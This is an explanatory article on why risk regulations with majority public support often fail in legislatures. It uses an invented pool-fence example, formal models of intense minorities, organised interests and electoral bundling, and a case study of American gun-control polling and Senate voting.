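# Intense minorities and shallow majorities in public support for risk regulation

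## What are salience and intensity, and why do they matter in risk regulation?

Risk regulation consists of rules meant to reduce the chance or size of a harm, such as background checks on people who buy guns or safety tests for AI models. Pollsters often find that most people favour such rules, but legislatures often decline to pass them. One explanation is that a poll counts people without measuring how much each of them cares. This explanation relies on two concepts. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds when they judge politicians or decide how to vote. Intensity is how much a person would give up to get the outcome they prefer.

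Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether owners of private swimming pools should have to fence them to keep small children from drowning. 700 say yes and 300 say no. The rule's top-line support, meaning the share of respondents who say they favour it regardless of how much they care, is 70%. Of the 300 opponents, 50 own pools, expect to pay $2,000 each for a fence, and would vote against any candidate who backed the rule. Only 14 of the 700 supporters would vote against a candidate who opposed it. The other 936 respondents would vote on taxes, schools or party. A candidate whose voters resemble this sample would therefore risk 50 votes per 1,000 by backing the rule and 14 by opposing it. The poll would still show 70% support if those two numbers were reversed.

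### Five things that polls run together

The direction of an opinion is the side a person takes, as when a bus driver tells a pollster that he supports fences. Many poll questions about policy record only this.

Strength of feeling is the emotion that comes with an opinion, such as the anger a homeowner feels whenever she hears about a rule. Psychologists treat emotion as one of many features that affect how strong an attitude is. Miller and Peterson (2004) list others, including certainty, knowledge and ambivalence, and note that until recently political scientists had mostly studied these features separately.

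Personal importance is a respondent's own rating of how much an issue matters to them. For example, a father of twins might tick "extremely important to me" beside pool safety. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison define it, following work in psychology, as a "subjective sense of the concern, caring, and significance" that a person attaches to an attitude. They distinguish it from judgements of national importance, since someone can think an issue matters a great deal to the country but very little to them.

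An issue's salience depends on what other issues are getting attention. In the week after a drowning leads the news, for example, a voter comparing two candidates thinks about pool safety.

Willingness to act is what a person would do about the opinion. For example, a pool owner might spend an evening speaking against the rule at a public hearing. Of the five, this is closest to intensity, because he gives up his evening to do it. But it is only a sign of intensity, since another owner may care just as much and have no free evening, or may think the hearing is a waste of time.

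One person can score high on some of these and low on others. A retired nurse may favour pool fences, feel strongly about them and rate them as extremely important, yet vote based on her pension without thinking about pools. A pool owner may be only mildly irritated by the rule but still write to his legislator, because a letter costs much less than a fence.

The five do tend to rise together across a whole population. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion* reports a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents about the federal budget deficit. Respondents for whom the deficit was more salient also knew more about it, held stronger opinions and were more likely to sign petitions, attend meetings and write letters. The psychologist Jon Krosnick wrote in *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990) that Americans who attach great personal importance to their view on a policy think about it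 often and tend to choose presidential candidates based on it.

Leeper and Robison found a much weaker link. They took 48 issue questions from surveys of US presidential elections between 1980 and 2008, and tested whether a voter's position on an issue predicted the vote better when the voter called that issue important. It clearly did for 8 of the 48 questions, while for 12 the estimate went in the opposite direction. Because people in real elections may copy the views of a candidate they already like, they also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between invented candidates whose positions varied at random, and again found no consistent effect. Their survey estimates were imprecise and on average leaned slightly in the expected direction, so importance ratings may well help predict the vote, but calling an issue extremely important is a poor indicator that someone would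 change their vote over it.

Salience has a more exact meaning in models of voting. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) sets out the standard version. A voter compares their own position with a politician's on each issue, multiplies each distance by a weight (the issue's salience), and adds up the results. The larger the total, the less the voter likes the politician. The weights for one voter sum to 1. Suppose a voter gives taxes a weight of 0.60, schools 0.39 and pool fences 0.01. Complete disagreement about fences (a distance of 1) adds 0.01 to the total, while a small disagreement about taxes (a distance of 0.1) adds 0.06. This voter can sincerely favour fences and still prefer the candidate who opposes them. Because the weights sum to 1, an issue can also lose salience without anyone caring less about it in absolute terms, for example when a recession makes voters care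 more about the economy.

What political scientists call intensity overlaps with salience. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations, which is nearly the same as Wlezien's weight. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, calls the concept of salience underspecified and at times contradictory. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* helps separate the two terms by distinguishing contextual salience, the attention an issue gets from important political actors, from individual salience, its importance to a particular person. A drowning in the news raises contextual salience for everybody, perhaps for two weeks. The owner facing a $2,000 bill still cares after the coverage ends, and his intensity is how much he would give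 up to avoid the bill.

### Issue publics, shallow majorities and intense minorities

The idea that different people care about different issues, and know little about the rest, goes back to the American political scientist Philip Converse. His 1964 essay on the beliefs of ordinary citizens used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Answers to one question, about government and private business in housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. Other questions fitted less well. If the model did hold for the typical question, about 30% of respondents would have fixed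 opinions. Half of the other 70% would match their earlier answer by chance, bringing the total to 65%, or 13 in 20.

Converse called the people with settled views on an issue its issue public. None of the eight he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, the smallest included less than 20%, and belonging to one only weakly predicted belonging to another. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) devised a new way to identify these groups and concluded that they exist but are smaller and have narrower concerns than scholars had presumed. In *Municipal Issue Publics*, Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux used a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians, 45% of whom named a municipal issue they cared about deeply. They identified 32 issue publics, including one concerned with snow removal.

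An issue public contains people on both sides, and the balance between them can differ from the balance in the population. A policy can therefore have a shallow majority for it and an intense minority against it. The majority favours the policy but would do little to get it, while the minority would change its votes, give money or take other action. In the invented poll, the 700 supporters are a shallow majority and the 50 pool owners are an intense minority. The other 250 opponents are as shallow as most of the supporters, so the intense minority is much smaller than the 30% who oppose the policy. People with shallow views can still be sincere, and many of the 700 may be intense about something else.

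Some members of an issue public are single-issue voters, who choose candidates based on that issue alone. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), the political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison write that people in issue publics are also more likely to vote, protest, write letters and give money to candidates. They use this to explain why some broadly popular policies fail in the United States, and give gun control as a leading example.

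### Why risk regulation is prone to the pattern

Hill traces part of the thinking about intensity to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote about policies that concentrate benefits on a few people and distribute the costs over many. Safety rules often do the reverse. Suppose the country in the example has 10 million households and 500,000 private pools. At $2,000 a fence, the rule costs $1 billion. Suppose also that it prevents deaths and injuries that people would together pay $2 billion to avoid. The benefit then averages $200 a household, in the form of a slightly lower chance of an already unlikely death or injury. The cost is $2,000 for each pool owner, who knows the bill is coming. Owners can also find one another easily, while the parents whose children are saved by the rule cannot, because nobody will ever know who they are.

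Researchers have often measured salience with the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name, unprompted, the main problem facing the country. Wlezien argues that this question mixes up an issue's importance with how much of a problem it is, meaning how far things fall short of what people want. He multiplies the two, so even a very important issue scores near zero while things are going well. Because people seldom complain that the environment is too clean or the nation too secure, a danger tends to drop out of the answers when a safety rule works, even if people value their safety as much as before. Many people may also see no problem to name when the harm has not yet happened.

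The pattern is a tendency that depends on who bears a rule's burdens and who benefits from it, and the intense minority may be the one that wants the rule. After a disaster the victims are identifiable, and bereaved parents may care more about pool fences than any pool owner does. Some safety rules also protect a small group, such as the neighbours of one chemical plant, while adding only a few cents to the price each customer pays for a product.

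### An intense minority, a local majority or an organised interest

Legislators may reject a rule that 70% of the country favours because a minority opposes it intensely, but there are other possible reasons. Opponents could be a majority in the constituencies whose representatives decide the vote, or a few wealthy firms could have influenced legislators with little voter involvement. A national poll would show the same level of support in all three cases.

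| Situation | Who stops the fence rule | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Intense minority | Pool owners, outnumbered in every district | Most voters in each district favour the rule, but opponents are likelier than supporters to vote or act on it |
| Local majority | Most voters in hot districts where nearly every house has a pool | A poll of those districts, with each person counted equally, finds most people against the rule |
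| Organised interest | A dozen pool builders who fear lower sales | Legislators who deal with the builders' lobbyists or take their money oppose the rule, even where few voters care about it |

The distinction matters because each case would take a different change to alter the outcome. Supporters could defeat an intense minority if they cared more. Caring more would do little against a local majority, because its legislators are already doing what most of their voters want. The outcome there depends on which body decides and how its seats are divided. Rules on lobbying and campaign money might do more against the pool builders than any change in public feeling.

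Arithmetic limits how much local majorities can explain. If half of a country's equal-sized districts opposed the rule by 51 to 49, support in the other half would have to be 91% for national support to reach 70%. Few issues divide places that sharply. Local majorities therefore matter most where districts with few people have as many seats as populous ones, where a bill needs more than a simple majority, or where a town or county decides for itself.

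Theory alone cannot settle which situation holds. In *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill (2022) assumes away the rival explanations to show that intensity and competition for votes can by themselves lead candidates to side with a minority, but this does not establish how often they are the cause. Real cases also mix the three. The pool builders might pay to send every owner a warning about the $2,000 and a letter ready to sign. A legislator who then receives 5,000 letters has to guess whether they came from an intense minority who will vote on the issue, or from owners who signed and forgot about it, in which case the legislator has mostly heard from a dozen firms.

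## Why can a small group that cares a lot defeat a majority that cares little?

A legislator who wants to keep her seat has to consider which voters she would lose by a decision. In a simplified example, 70 of every 100 of her voters favour a law and 30 oppose it. If she blocks the law, each voter who favours it has a 1% chance of deserting her. If she passes it, each voter who opposes it has a 5% chance of doing so. On average she loses 70 × 0.01 = 0.7 votes by blocking the law and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 by passing it, so she loses fewer votes by blocking it, even though most of her voters want it.

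The general condition follows from the same sum. Let M be the size of the majority and m the size of the minority, and let R and r be the probabilities that their disappointed members desert her. The minority prevails when its wishes cost more to ignore:

m × r > M × R, or equivalently r / R > M / m

The minority wins if the ratio of its response rate to the majority's is greater than the ratio of the majority's size to its own. Here the size ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, and the opponents respond at five times the supporters' rate, so they win. They would also win with only 20% of voters, where the size ratio is 4. With 10%, the size ratio would be 9 and the law would pass. In the pool-fence poll, 2% of supporters and about 17% of opponents would vote on the issue, a rate about eight times as high among opponents.

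Small changes in behaviour can reverse the result. In a sample of 1,000 voters, the legislator would lose the votes of 15 opponents of the law by passing it and 7 supporters by blocking it. If nine more of the 700 supporters became willing to desert her, she would do better to pass it. The result also depends on whether deserters switch to her rival, which changes the margin between them by two votes, or stay at home, which changes it by one. If all the deserting opponents switched and all the deserting supporters stayed at home, the break-even ratio would fall by half, to about 1.2.

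This sum leaves out what her rival promises, and it assumes that she knows how each side will respond.

### How candidates compete for intense voters

Hill's theory, set out in *Frustrated Majorities* and an accompanying article, deals with both omissions. In the article's model, two candidates compete for three voters, two of whom want one policy while the third wants the opposite. The candidates want votes, have no views on the policy and gain nothing from donors. They know which policy each voter wants but not how strongly. Each voter knows what he wants, and the winner keeps her promise. These assumptions exclude corruption, voter ignorance and politicians who misread the polls.

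Voters also react to things other than the policy, such as a scandal or a recession. Hill represents these with a random number for each voter, which may favour either candidate. In one of his examples, this number can fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and each voter's intensity is either 1 or 6. Suppose the two majority voters have intensity 1 and the minority voter has intensity 6. Candidate A promises the minority's policy and candidate B promises the majority's. The minority voter chooses A unless the random number is above 6, so A has an 80% chance of winning that vote. Each majority voter chooses A only if the random number is below −1, so A has a 45% chance of winning each of their votes. A can expect 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.7 votes, and B can expect 1.3.

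Candidate B would do better to copy candidate A, and each could then expect 1.5 votes. The majority then cannot get its policy by electing either candidate, because both promise what the minority wants.

A small group that cares a lot can defeat a larger one because its members respond more predictably to candidates' positions. When the candidates differ, a majority voter has a 55% chance of choosing the one who agrees with him and a 45% chance of choosing the other, so his support is worth a tenth of a vote. A minority voter's chances are 80% and 20%, so his support is worth six tenths. Candidates side with the minority voter whenever his intensity is at least the sum of the other two voters' intensities. Against two mild voters, he needs an intensity of 2, which matches the break-even ratio for an electorate divided two to one.

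This result depends on the random numbers, which represent the other things voters care about. An intense minority can win only if these influence how the majority votes. If everyone voted on the policy alone, B would win by two votes to one every time.

A minority can still be too small or too mild to win. Hill (2022), in *Model Extensions*, finds that a minority of any size can prevail if it cares enough, but candidates do not side with every intense minority. He also adds a second policy that all voters care about equally, and both candidates always side with the majority on it. A minority's advantage therefore comes from caring more than the majority does, and an issue on which everybody feels strongly should go the majority's way.

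Candidates cannot see how strongly voters feel, and voters have reason to exaggerate. A mild opponent loses nothing by telling a pollster that he is furious. Hill argues that people who care a lot therefore prove it by making a sacrifice, such as giving money or volunteering for a campaign. In one equilibrium of the model (a set of choices that nobody would gain by changing alone), only the intense minority voter does this. His sacrifice must be at least as large as the value of the whole policy to a mild voter, since otherwise a mild voter might imitate him. This equilibrium also requires intense feelings to be fairly rare, with each voter's probability of having them below about 0.3.

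In another equilibrium, every intense voter acts, whichever side they are on. In Hill's example, each voter has a 25% chance of being intense, and acting lowers a voter's utility by 0.5625. Candidates side with the minority only if its voter acts and both majority voters stay quiet. The chance that both majority voters are mild is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, or about 56%. An intense minority voter gains 6 from winning, so acting gains him 6 × 0.5625 − 0.5625, or about 2.8, on average, while staying quiet gains him nothing. He still loses about 44% of the time, because at least one majority voter is also intense and acts.

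In this model, a voter who stays silent may still care. Hill finds a third equilibrium in which one majority voter never acts, however much she cares, because she can usually rely on the other to act. Candidates who understand this still take her into account, choosing their policy based on how likely they think she is to care.

### One vote for a whole platform

Hill's voters weigh one policy against everything else, but voters in a real election choose between platforms that cover many issues. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt showed in 1976 how a party can win with an unpopular position on every issue. Drutman retells their example in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*. Two parties, Red and Black, disagree about three issues. Three groups, each with 20% of the voters, choose a party based on a different issue. The remaining 40%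 agree with Red about everything. The table shows which party each group agrees with, using invented issues.

| Group | Share of voters | Pool fences | School meals | Road tolls | Decides on | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Black | Red | Red | Pool fences | Black |
| B | 20% | Red | Black | Red | School meals | Black |
| C | 20% | Red | Red | Black | Road tolls | Black |
| D | 40% | Red | Red | Red | All three | Red |

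On pool fences, only group A disagrees with Red, so Red's position has 80% support. Red's positions on school meals and road tolls also have 80% support. Yet groups A, B and C all vote for Black, which wins with 60% of the vote. Each of these groups accepts two policies it dislikes to get the one it wants most.

Red can respond by dropping its support for pool fences. Group A then sees no difference between the parties on its main issue, agrees with Red on the other two, and has reason to switch. If it does, and group D stays loyal, Red has 60% of the vote. Neither party now supports fences, so the policy fails whichever one wins, just as in Hill's model, even though four in five voters want it.

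Rae and Daudt's original version does not require intense voters. Groups A, B and C each agree with Black on two of the three issues and give all three equal weight. They vote for Black, which again wins 60% of the vote, although 60% of voters prefer Red's position on each issue. Bundling can therefore frustrate a majority even when everybody cares equally, so a popular policy's defeat in a general election is not by itself evidence of an intense minority. This version is probably uncommon. Rae and Daudt's result is also called the Ostrogorski paradox, and *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the probability of its strict form below 2% for three issues and a large electorate. That estimate does not cover the version with single-issue voters, who make the result easier to produce because they can ignore every issue but one.

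Drutman looked for both effects in Americans' voting intentions for the 2024 presidential election, using their views on abortion, health care, immigration and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. About 27% of respondents agreed with the Democrats on all four topics, and about 15% with the Republicans. Those who agreed with each party on two topics preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden by 49% to 28%. Drutman concludes that voters with mixed views give more weight to the topics on which they agree with Republicans. He may be right, but these voters could have been influenced by inflation, their opinion of Biden or party loyalty, which the four topics don't measure.

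### Who gets organised

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson examined why some groups with a common interest organise more easily than others. When a group succeeds in passing or blocking a law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing. Each member is therefore tempted to let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. If enough members free ride, the work never gets done.

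The pool fence rule in the earlier example shows why a group's size matters. It would cost 500,000 owners $2,000 each and bring 10 million households an average benefit of $200. Suppose a successful national campaign on either side costs $10 million. Supporters could fund theirs with $1 from each household. But one household's dollar makes no noticeable difference to the campaign, so each household has little reason to contribute. Now suppose the largest of a dozen pool builders would lose $15 million in profits if the rule passed. That firm gains by paying for the whole opposing campaign, even if the other eleven contribute nothing. Olson called a group like this privileged, because at least one member has enough at stake to act alone.

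The argument fits the pool builders better than the pool owners. Each owner has ten times as much at stake as the average household, but 500,000 people are still a large group, and a $20 donation from one of them changes nothing. Olson argued that large groups organise when they can offer members something that outsiders cannot have, which he called a selective incentive. An owners' association might sell its members cheap insurance and spend part of the income on lobbying. It would then have money for politics even if most members had joined for the insurance.

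Voting takes less effort than running a campaign. An owner who is going to the polls anyway does no extra work by voting against a legislator because of her vote on fences. He does have to know how she voted, but an association can tell him. So an intense minority can punish a legislator without completely solving Olson's collective action problem, as long as someone tracks how she votes.

Hill's model faces a free-rider problem in a large electorate, because one voter's letter or donation is very unlikely to change a candidate's mind. He therefore assumes that candidates regard a group as intense only if every member acts, which makes each member's action decisive and gives each a reason to act. This is a demanding assumption for 500,000 pool owners, since one who forgot to write would convince the candidates that the whole group was mild. The assumption affects Hill's explanation of why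 individuals in a large group bother to write or donate, but the first half of his theory, in which candidates favour voters who respond more predictably, does not need it.

In *The Politics of Regulation*, a book he edited in 1980, James Q. Wilson developed a way to classify whole policies by how widely their costs and benefits are spread. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, an online guide to the book, he had sent students to study government agencies to test economic theories he thought were misguided, chiefly the theory that industries capture the agencies that regulate them. A policy's costs can be concentrated on a few people or dispersed over many, and so can its benefits, which gives four combinations. Their names in the table come from The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a former student's recollection, and the general examples come from Stanford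 University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The pool policies are invented.

| Costs | Benefits | Type of politics | General example | Pool policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Telecommunications | Insurers, instead of owners, must pay for drownings |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes | Owners must pay for fences |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client | River and harbour projects | Taxpayers subsidise private pools |
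| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare | Taxpayers fund swimming lessons for all children |

Many safety rules, like the fences, fall in the entrepreneurial category. Such a rule needs an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who are not pressing it themselves, such as a senator who wants a reputation or a campaigner with a talent for publicity. Wilson's examples included bills on pollution and car safety. The United States passed several of these in the 1960s and 1970s, so concentrated costs make defeat more likely but not certain.

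The classification also implies that a rule's design affects who fights it. If taxpayers paid for the fences, pool owners would lose their main reason to object, although a fence manufacturer might then lobby for a larger programme than the public needs. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) compares Wilson with the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who sorted policies by how the state uses coercion. Wilson sorted changes in policy, so adopting a rule and repealing it can belong to different categories. For example, an owner who has already built a fence would save little from repeal and may not campaign for it.

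Wilson's grid is less useful when people feel strongly about something that costs them little. A campaigner against abortion may have no money at stake and still choose every candidate by their position on it. The grid helps predict which economic interests will organise, but predicting how voters will behave requires separately measuring how strongly they feel.

### When a legislator changes sides

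Hill's candidates have no opinions about policy, but many real legislators do. In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) modeled when such legislators vote against their own opinions to please single-issue voters. An incumbent serves a two-period term and faces re-election at the end of it. In each period she votes on a policy that only minorities of the electorate care about intensely. She wants both to stay in office and to get the policy she believes in.

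Suppose a senator supports pool fences and is willing to lose up to 1 vote in 100 over them. If she votes for fences early in her term, she loses the votes of 10% of the state's single-issue opponents, because many will have forgotten by election day. If she votes for them late in her term, she loses 40%. If those opponents are 2 of every 100 voters, she would lose 0.2 votes early or 0.8 late, so she supports fences both times. If they are 20 of every 100, she would lose 2 or 8, so she opposes fences both times. If they are 5 of every 100, she would lose 0.5 or 2, so she supports fences early in her term and opposes them late.

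Bouton and colleagues use the model to predict that legislators who disagree with a strong single-issue minority will move towards it as an election approaches, but only where the minority is of intermediate size. They expect no change from legislators who already agree with the minority, are retiring or hold safe seats. They also expect no change where single-issue voters on the two sides are equally strong, because a legislator who changed sides would lose about as many of them as she gained.

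They tested these predictions on votes in the US Senate, where members serve six years and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any given vote some senators are close to an election and others are not. They examined gun control, the environment and reproductive rights, and found the largest shifts on gun control. On the environment, the single-issue minority wants more regulation. Republican senators, who usually vote against it, became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to vote for it in the last two years of their terms. Republicans who were retiring or had safe seats did not change how they voted. On reproductive rights, where both sides have devoted single-issue voters, neither party's senators changed how they voted over their terms.

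The environmental shift is small, so most Republican environmental votes had other causes. Comparing early and late votes also misses part of the minority's influence. In the invented state with 20 single-issue opponents per 100 voters, the senator opposes fences throughout her term, so the comparison would find no effect. Finding no shift can therefore mean either that a minority is powerless or that it is strong enough to win all the time.

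### Other ways for a majority to lose

*Majoritarian Politics and Minority Interests* (Hill, 2022) calls explanations based on special interests or voters' failings incomplete, so they could still be partly right. Legislatures could also reject a popular rule because of their procedures, how they allocate seats, or inertia. Each of these explanations, like one based on donations, has consequences that an explanation based on intensity does not.

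Procedures give some minorities a veto. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) describes supermajority rules, under which a proposal needs more than half the votes to replace the status quo. If a bill needs two-thirds and 60 of 100 legislators support it, it fails, even if the other 40 barely care and no voter has written to them. When a veto is the cause, most legislators vote for the bill and it still fails, but it should pass once the legislature lowers the threshold. Intense opposition changes how legislators vote, so it can defeat a popular bill even where a simple majority is enough. A veto and intense opposition can also work together, because opponents who need only 34 of 100 legislators to block a bill can concentrate on the 34 who have most to fear from them.

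A majority can also lose because of how its voters are spread across districts. In an example of Miller's, 15 voters live in five districts of three. One party wins all the votes in two districts and one vote in each of the other three, so it has 9 of the 15 votes (60%) but loses the legislature by three seats to two. As with the hot districts full of pools, legislators would then be voting with most of their own constituents, whereas if intensity were the explanation, some would be voting against them. Kirby Goidel, Nicholas Davis and Keith Gaddie argued in a review of Hill's book that intensity matters more in American politics because districts aggregate opinion imperfectly, and that majorities would presumably lose less often under proportional representation. Comparing countries with different electoral systems could test this, but only in countries where the two sides care to a similar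 degree.

The influence of donors is harder to separate from that of intense voters, except on technical rules that few voters follow. Bouton and colleagues consider money an unlikely explanation for their results because campaign contributions connected with their three issues came to only about 1.5% of those connected with finance and insurance. This is some evidence against a role for money, but even a small sum can have a large effect if nobody is spending on the other side. Their findings on timing and retirement fit either explanation, since a senator needs donations most before an election and hardly at all once she has decided to retire. The prediction about intermediate size is a better test, because a national organisation can send money to any state but can find single-issue voters only where they live. Bouton and colleagues found that Republicans became greener before elections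 only in states where membership of environmental groups was neither very low nor very high, which is easier to explain as a response to voters than to donors. But groups might also choose to spend their money in states where they have some members and could use more influence.

Status quo bias can block a popular proposal even when nobody opposes it, because legislators have little time, drafting a law takes effort, and existing rules stay in place until someone changes them. If this is the main obstacle, popular proposals should fail about as often when the opposition is mild as when it is intense, and old rules that most people dislike should survive too. An intense minority can defend existing policy, but it can also push through a new policy against the wishes of a majority. Status quo bias also does not explain why a senator would vote differently in the fifth year of a term than in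 the second. A researcher who looked only at failed proposals could easily confuse the two explanations, because in those cases the intense minority wants to keep the status quo.

Politicians may also be wrong about what their voters want. Hill's model excludes this by assuming that candidates know every voter's position. In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill acknowledges that his book does not explore what happens when candidates are uncertain, or when intensity is easier to see than position. He replies that his main result does not depend on hidden information, because candidates who knew every voter's position and intensity would still sometimes side with the minority. But legislators who have misread their voters can produce the same outcome. One way to tell the two cases apart would be to show legislators an accurate poll of their districts.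 Those who had misjudged opinion would have a reason to change their votes, while those who had correctly counted the voters likely to desert them would learn nothing new.

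## Why do gun laws that most Americans support fail in Congress?

Gun control in the United States is a standard example of an intense minority defeating a shallow majority, and one of the few cases where researchers can check each step of the explanation. Pollsters have asked about the same law since 1959, surveys have measured how strongly each side feels, and senators have voted on guns often enough for economists to look for patterns in their votes.

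Smith (1980), in *The 75% Solution*, collected 16 national surveys from 1959 to 1977 that asked about a law requiring people to get a police permit before buying a gun. About three-quarters of people with an opinion favoured it. Opposition was between 22% and 28% in 14 of the surveys. It fell to 18% in December 1963, just after President Kennedy's assassination, and reached 31% in August 1966. Support has stayed high since 1977, but Congress has never passed a general permit law.

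Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, when public attention to guns was at its highest, although opinion had hardly changed. Smith counted about one magazine article a year on gun control in the early 1960s and 47 in 1968–69. Opposition to permits was 25% in both 1967 and 1971. The assassinations of 1968 may have influenced legislators directly, not only by putting guns in the news, so attention alone may not have produced the law.

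Public support for gun laws in the mid-2020s varies by measure. Stanford Public Pulse, a Stanford University project that compiles national polls, reports that about nine in ten Americans favour background checks on all gun buyers, including in private sales. Support for banning assault-style weapons ranges from 49% to 65%, depending on the wording, and large majorities oppose banning handguns. Much of this polling dates from 2022 and 2023, often from just after a mass shooting, when support may be unusually high.

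People divide more evenly on general questions about guns. In a September 2025 poll cited in Stanford Public Pulse's *Second Amendment and Gun Rights*, 59% said that controlling gun violence mattered more than protecting gun rights. In a 2024 poll, 51% chose gun rights over "controlling gun ownership". Because it is much less clear that most Americans want gun control in general, the puzzle is why Congress rejects particular rules, especially background checks.

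### Both sides feel strongly, but one side acts

In the late 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser named this puzzle the gun-control paradox. A common explanation was that opponents of gun permits, though fewer, felt much more strongly than supporters. Schuman and Presser tested this explanation in a 1978 national survey, and Schuman repeated the questions in 2011.

Both surveys asked whether people would favour a permit law or thought it would "interfere too much with the right of citizens to own guns". Majorities favoured permits both times. *The Gun Control Paradox*, in Contexts, reports a split of 57% to 43% in 2011. Each survey then measured the strength of people's opinions in three ways. The political scientist John Sides compared the results in Washington Monthly, but warned that the two surveys reached people differently, which makes changes over time hard to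 judge.

| Measure | Question | 1978 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of feeling | Compared with other public issues, how strong are your feelings about gun permits? | Supporters felt slightly more strongly | Supporters felt more strongly |
| Weight in voting | How important is a candidate's position on permits when you vote for Congress? | Opponents rated it slightly higher | Opponents rated it slightly higher |
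| Past action | Have you ever written to an official about permits, or given money to a group concerned with them? | Opponents were much likelier to have acted | Opponents were much likelier to have acted, by a wider margin |

Supporters outnumbered opponents and reported stronger feelings, but opponents were more likely to act. In 2011, 13% of opponents had both written to an official and given money, compared with 3% of supporters. In a sample of 1,000 people with the same split between supporters and opponents, that would be 56 active opponents and 17 active supporters.

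Opponents were 4.3 times as likely as supporters to have taken both actions, and supporters outnumbered them by only 1.3 to 1, so the gap easily passes the previous section's break-even test. Opponents would still have the advantage if supporters outnumbered them three to one, as they usually do in surveys that do not mention gun owners' rights. They would lose it if 90% favoured the rule, because they would then need to respond at more than nine times the supporters' rate. The remaining opponents may well be that committed, but a gap measured on permits is not enough to establish that.

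People can write letters without voting on the issue, so this calculation only suggests how elections would turn out. Some respondents may also have wrongly recalled sending letters.

In the 1978 survey, Schuman and Presser (1981), in *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found that strength of feeling was closely related to action among opponents of gun control but not among supporters. Opponents who considered the issue most important were quite likely to have acted on it, but equally concerned supporters were not. They suggested that opponents might have better organisations. A gun owner who belongs to an active association gets a warning, an address and a draft letter, while an equally worried parent has to work out alone when to write, to whom and what to say. Alternatively, supporters may have overstated their feelings, since saying that you care about gun deaths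 takes no effort. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Later surveys found the same gap in political activity. In January 2013, 51% of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was more important to control gun ownership than to protect the right to own guns, while 45% said the opposite. *Gun Rights Proponents Have Been More Politically Active than Gun Control Supporters* (Drake, 2013) reports that the gun-rights group was more likely than the gun-control group to have given money to an organisation that took a position on gun policy (23% and 5%) and to have contacted a public official (15% and 8%). The two groups were much closer on actions that take less effort, such as signing petitions (12% and 10%) and posting opinions on social networks (19% and 15%).

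In a 2017 Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2017), 28% of gun owners had given money to such groups and 21% had contacted an official, compared with 10% and 12% of non-owners. Many non-owners have no firm view on gun policy, so these figures are weaker evidence of how the two sides of the gun debate differ.

### How gun owners organised

A permit law requires a gun owner to fill out a form and perhaps pay a fee and wait, which seems too small a burden to decide anyone's vote for senator. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights group, gave owners a stronger reason to vote on the issue by turning gun ownership into a social identity. He studied 872 editorials from the group's magazine, 422 of them mostly about gun control. He recorded, among other things, whether each one encouraged readers to see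 themselves as a group, described gun owners as under threat, or called on them to act. In his account, the NRA spent decades describing gun owners as law-abiding patriots and new proposals as attacks on them. Owners who accept this view see a permit law as a threat to their identity as well as an inconvenience.

Editorials cannot show how far the NRA created this feeling, because people who already saw themselves this way were the most likely to join. But the group clearly helped its members act. It also had a way around the free-rider problem described by Mancur Olson. Unlike gun-control groups, which had no hobby to offer, it could attract people with shooting competitions, training and a magazine, and then ask them to write to Congress.

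In the 2011 survey, 34% of the opponents who had both written and given money were NRA members, compared with 4% of the other opponents. Excluding NRA members leaves about 37 of these active opponents in the sample of 1,000, still more than twice the 17 active supporters. The NRA may have reached some of these non-members, but its membership does not account for most of the gap.

Kristin Goss, another political scientist, asked in her 2006 book *Disarmed* why Americans who wanted gun control had not built a comparable movement. She blamed a shortage of wealthy or official patrons, the difficulty of finding a message that moved supporters to act, and the strategy of gun control leaders. These leaders often pursued the national laws they thought would work best and neglected smaller campaigns that could have attracted members.

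Bouton and his co-authors, writing on ProMarket, quote Goss's description of gun owners as a "highly motivated, intense minority" facing a "relatively apathetic majority". The word "apathetic" is a better description of how supporters of gun laws behave than of how they say they feel. If they cared but nobody had organised them, a new group could narrow the gap between the two sides quite quickly, whereas better organisation would achieve little if they were indifferent.

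### Do senators vote differently as elections approach?

Surveys can show that opponents of gun laws act on their views more than supporters do, but not whether legislators respond. To test this, Bouton and colleagues examined 1,460 votes that US senators cast on gun legislation between 1994 and 2012, using a list of relevant votes from Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group. They assumed that Democratic senators generally wanted tighter gun laws and Republicans did not, so only Democrats would be torn between their own views and those of single-issue gun voters.

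They compared senators close to an election with others voting at the same time. They also compared the same senator's votes over time, which guards against the possibility that Senate leaders scheduled gun votes when particular Democrats were close to an election.

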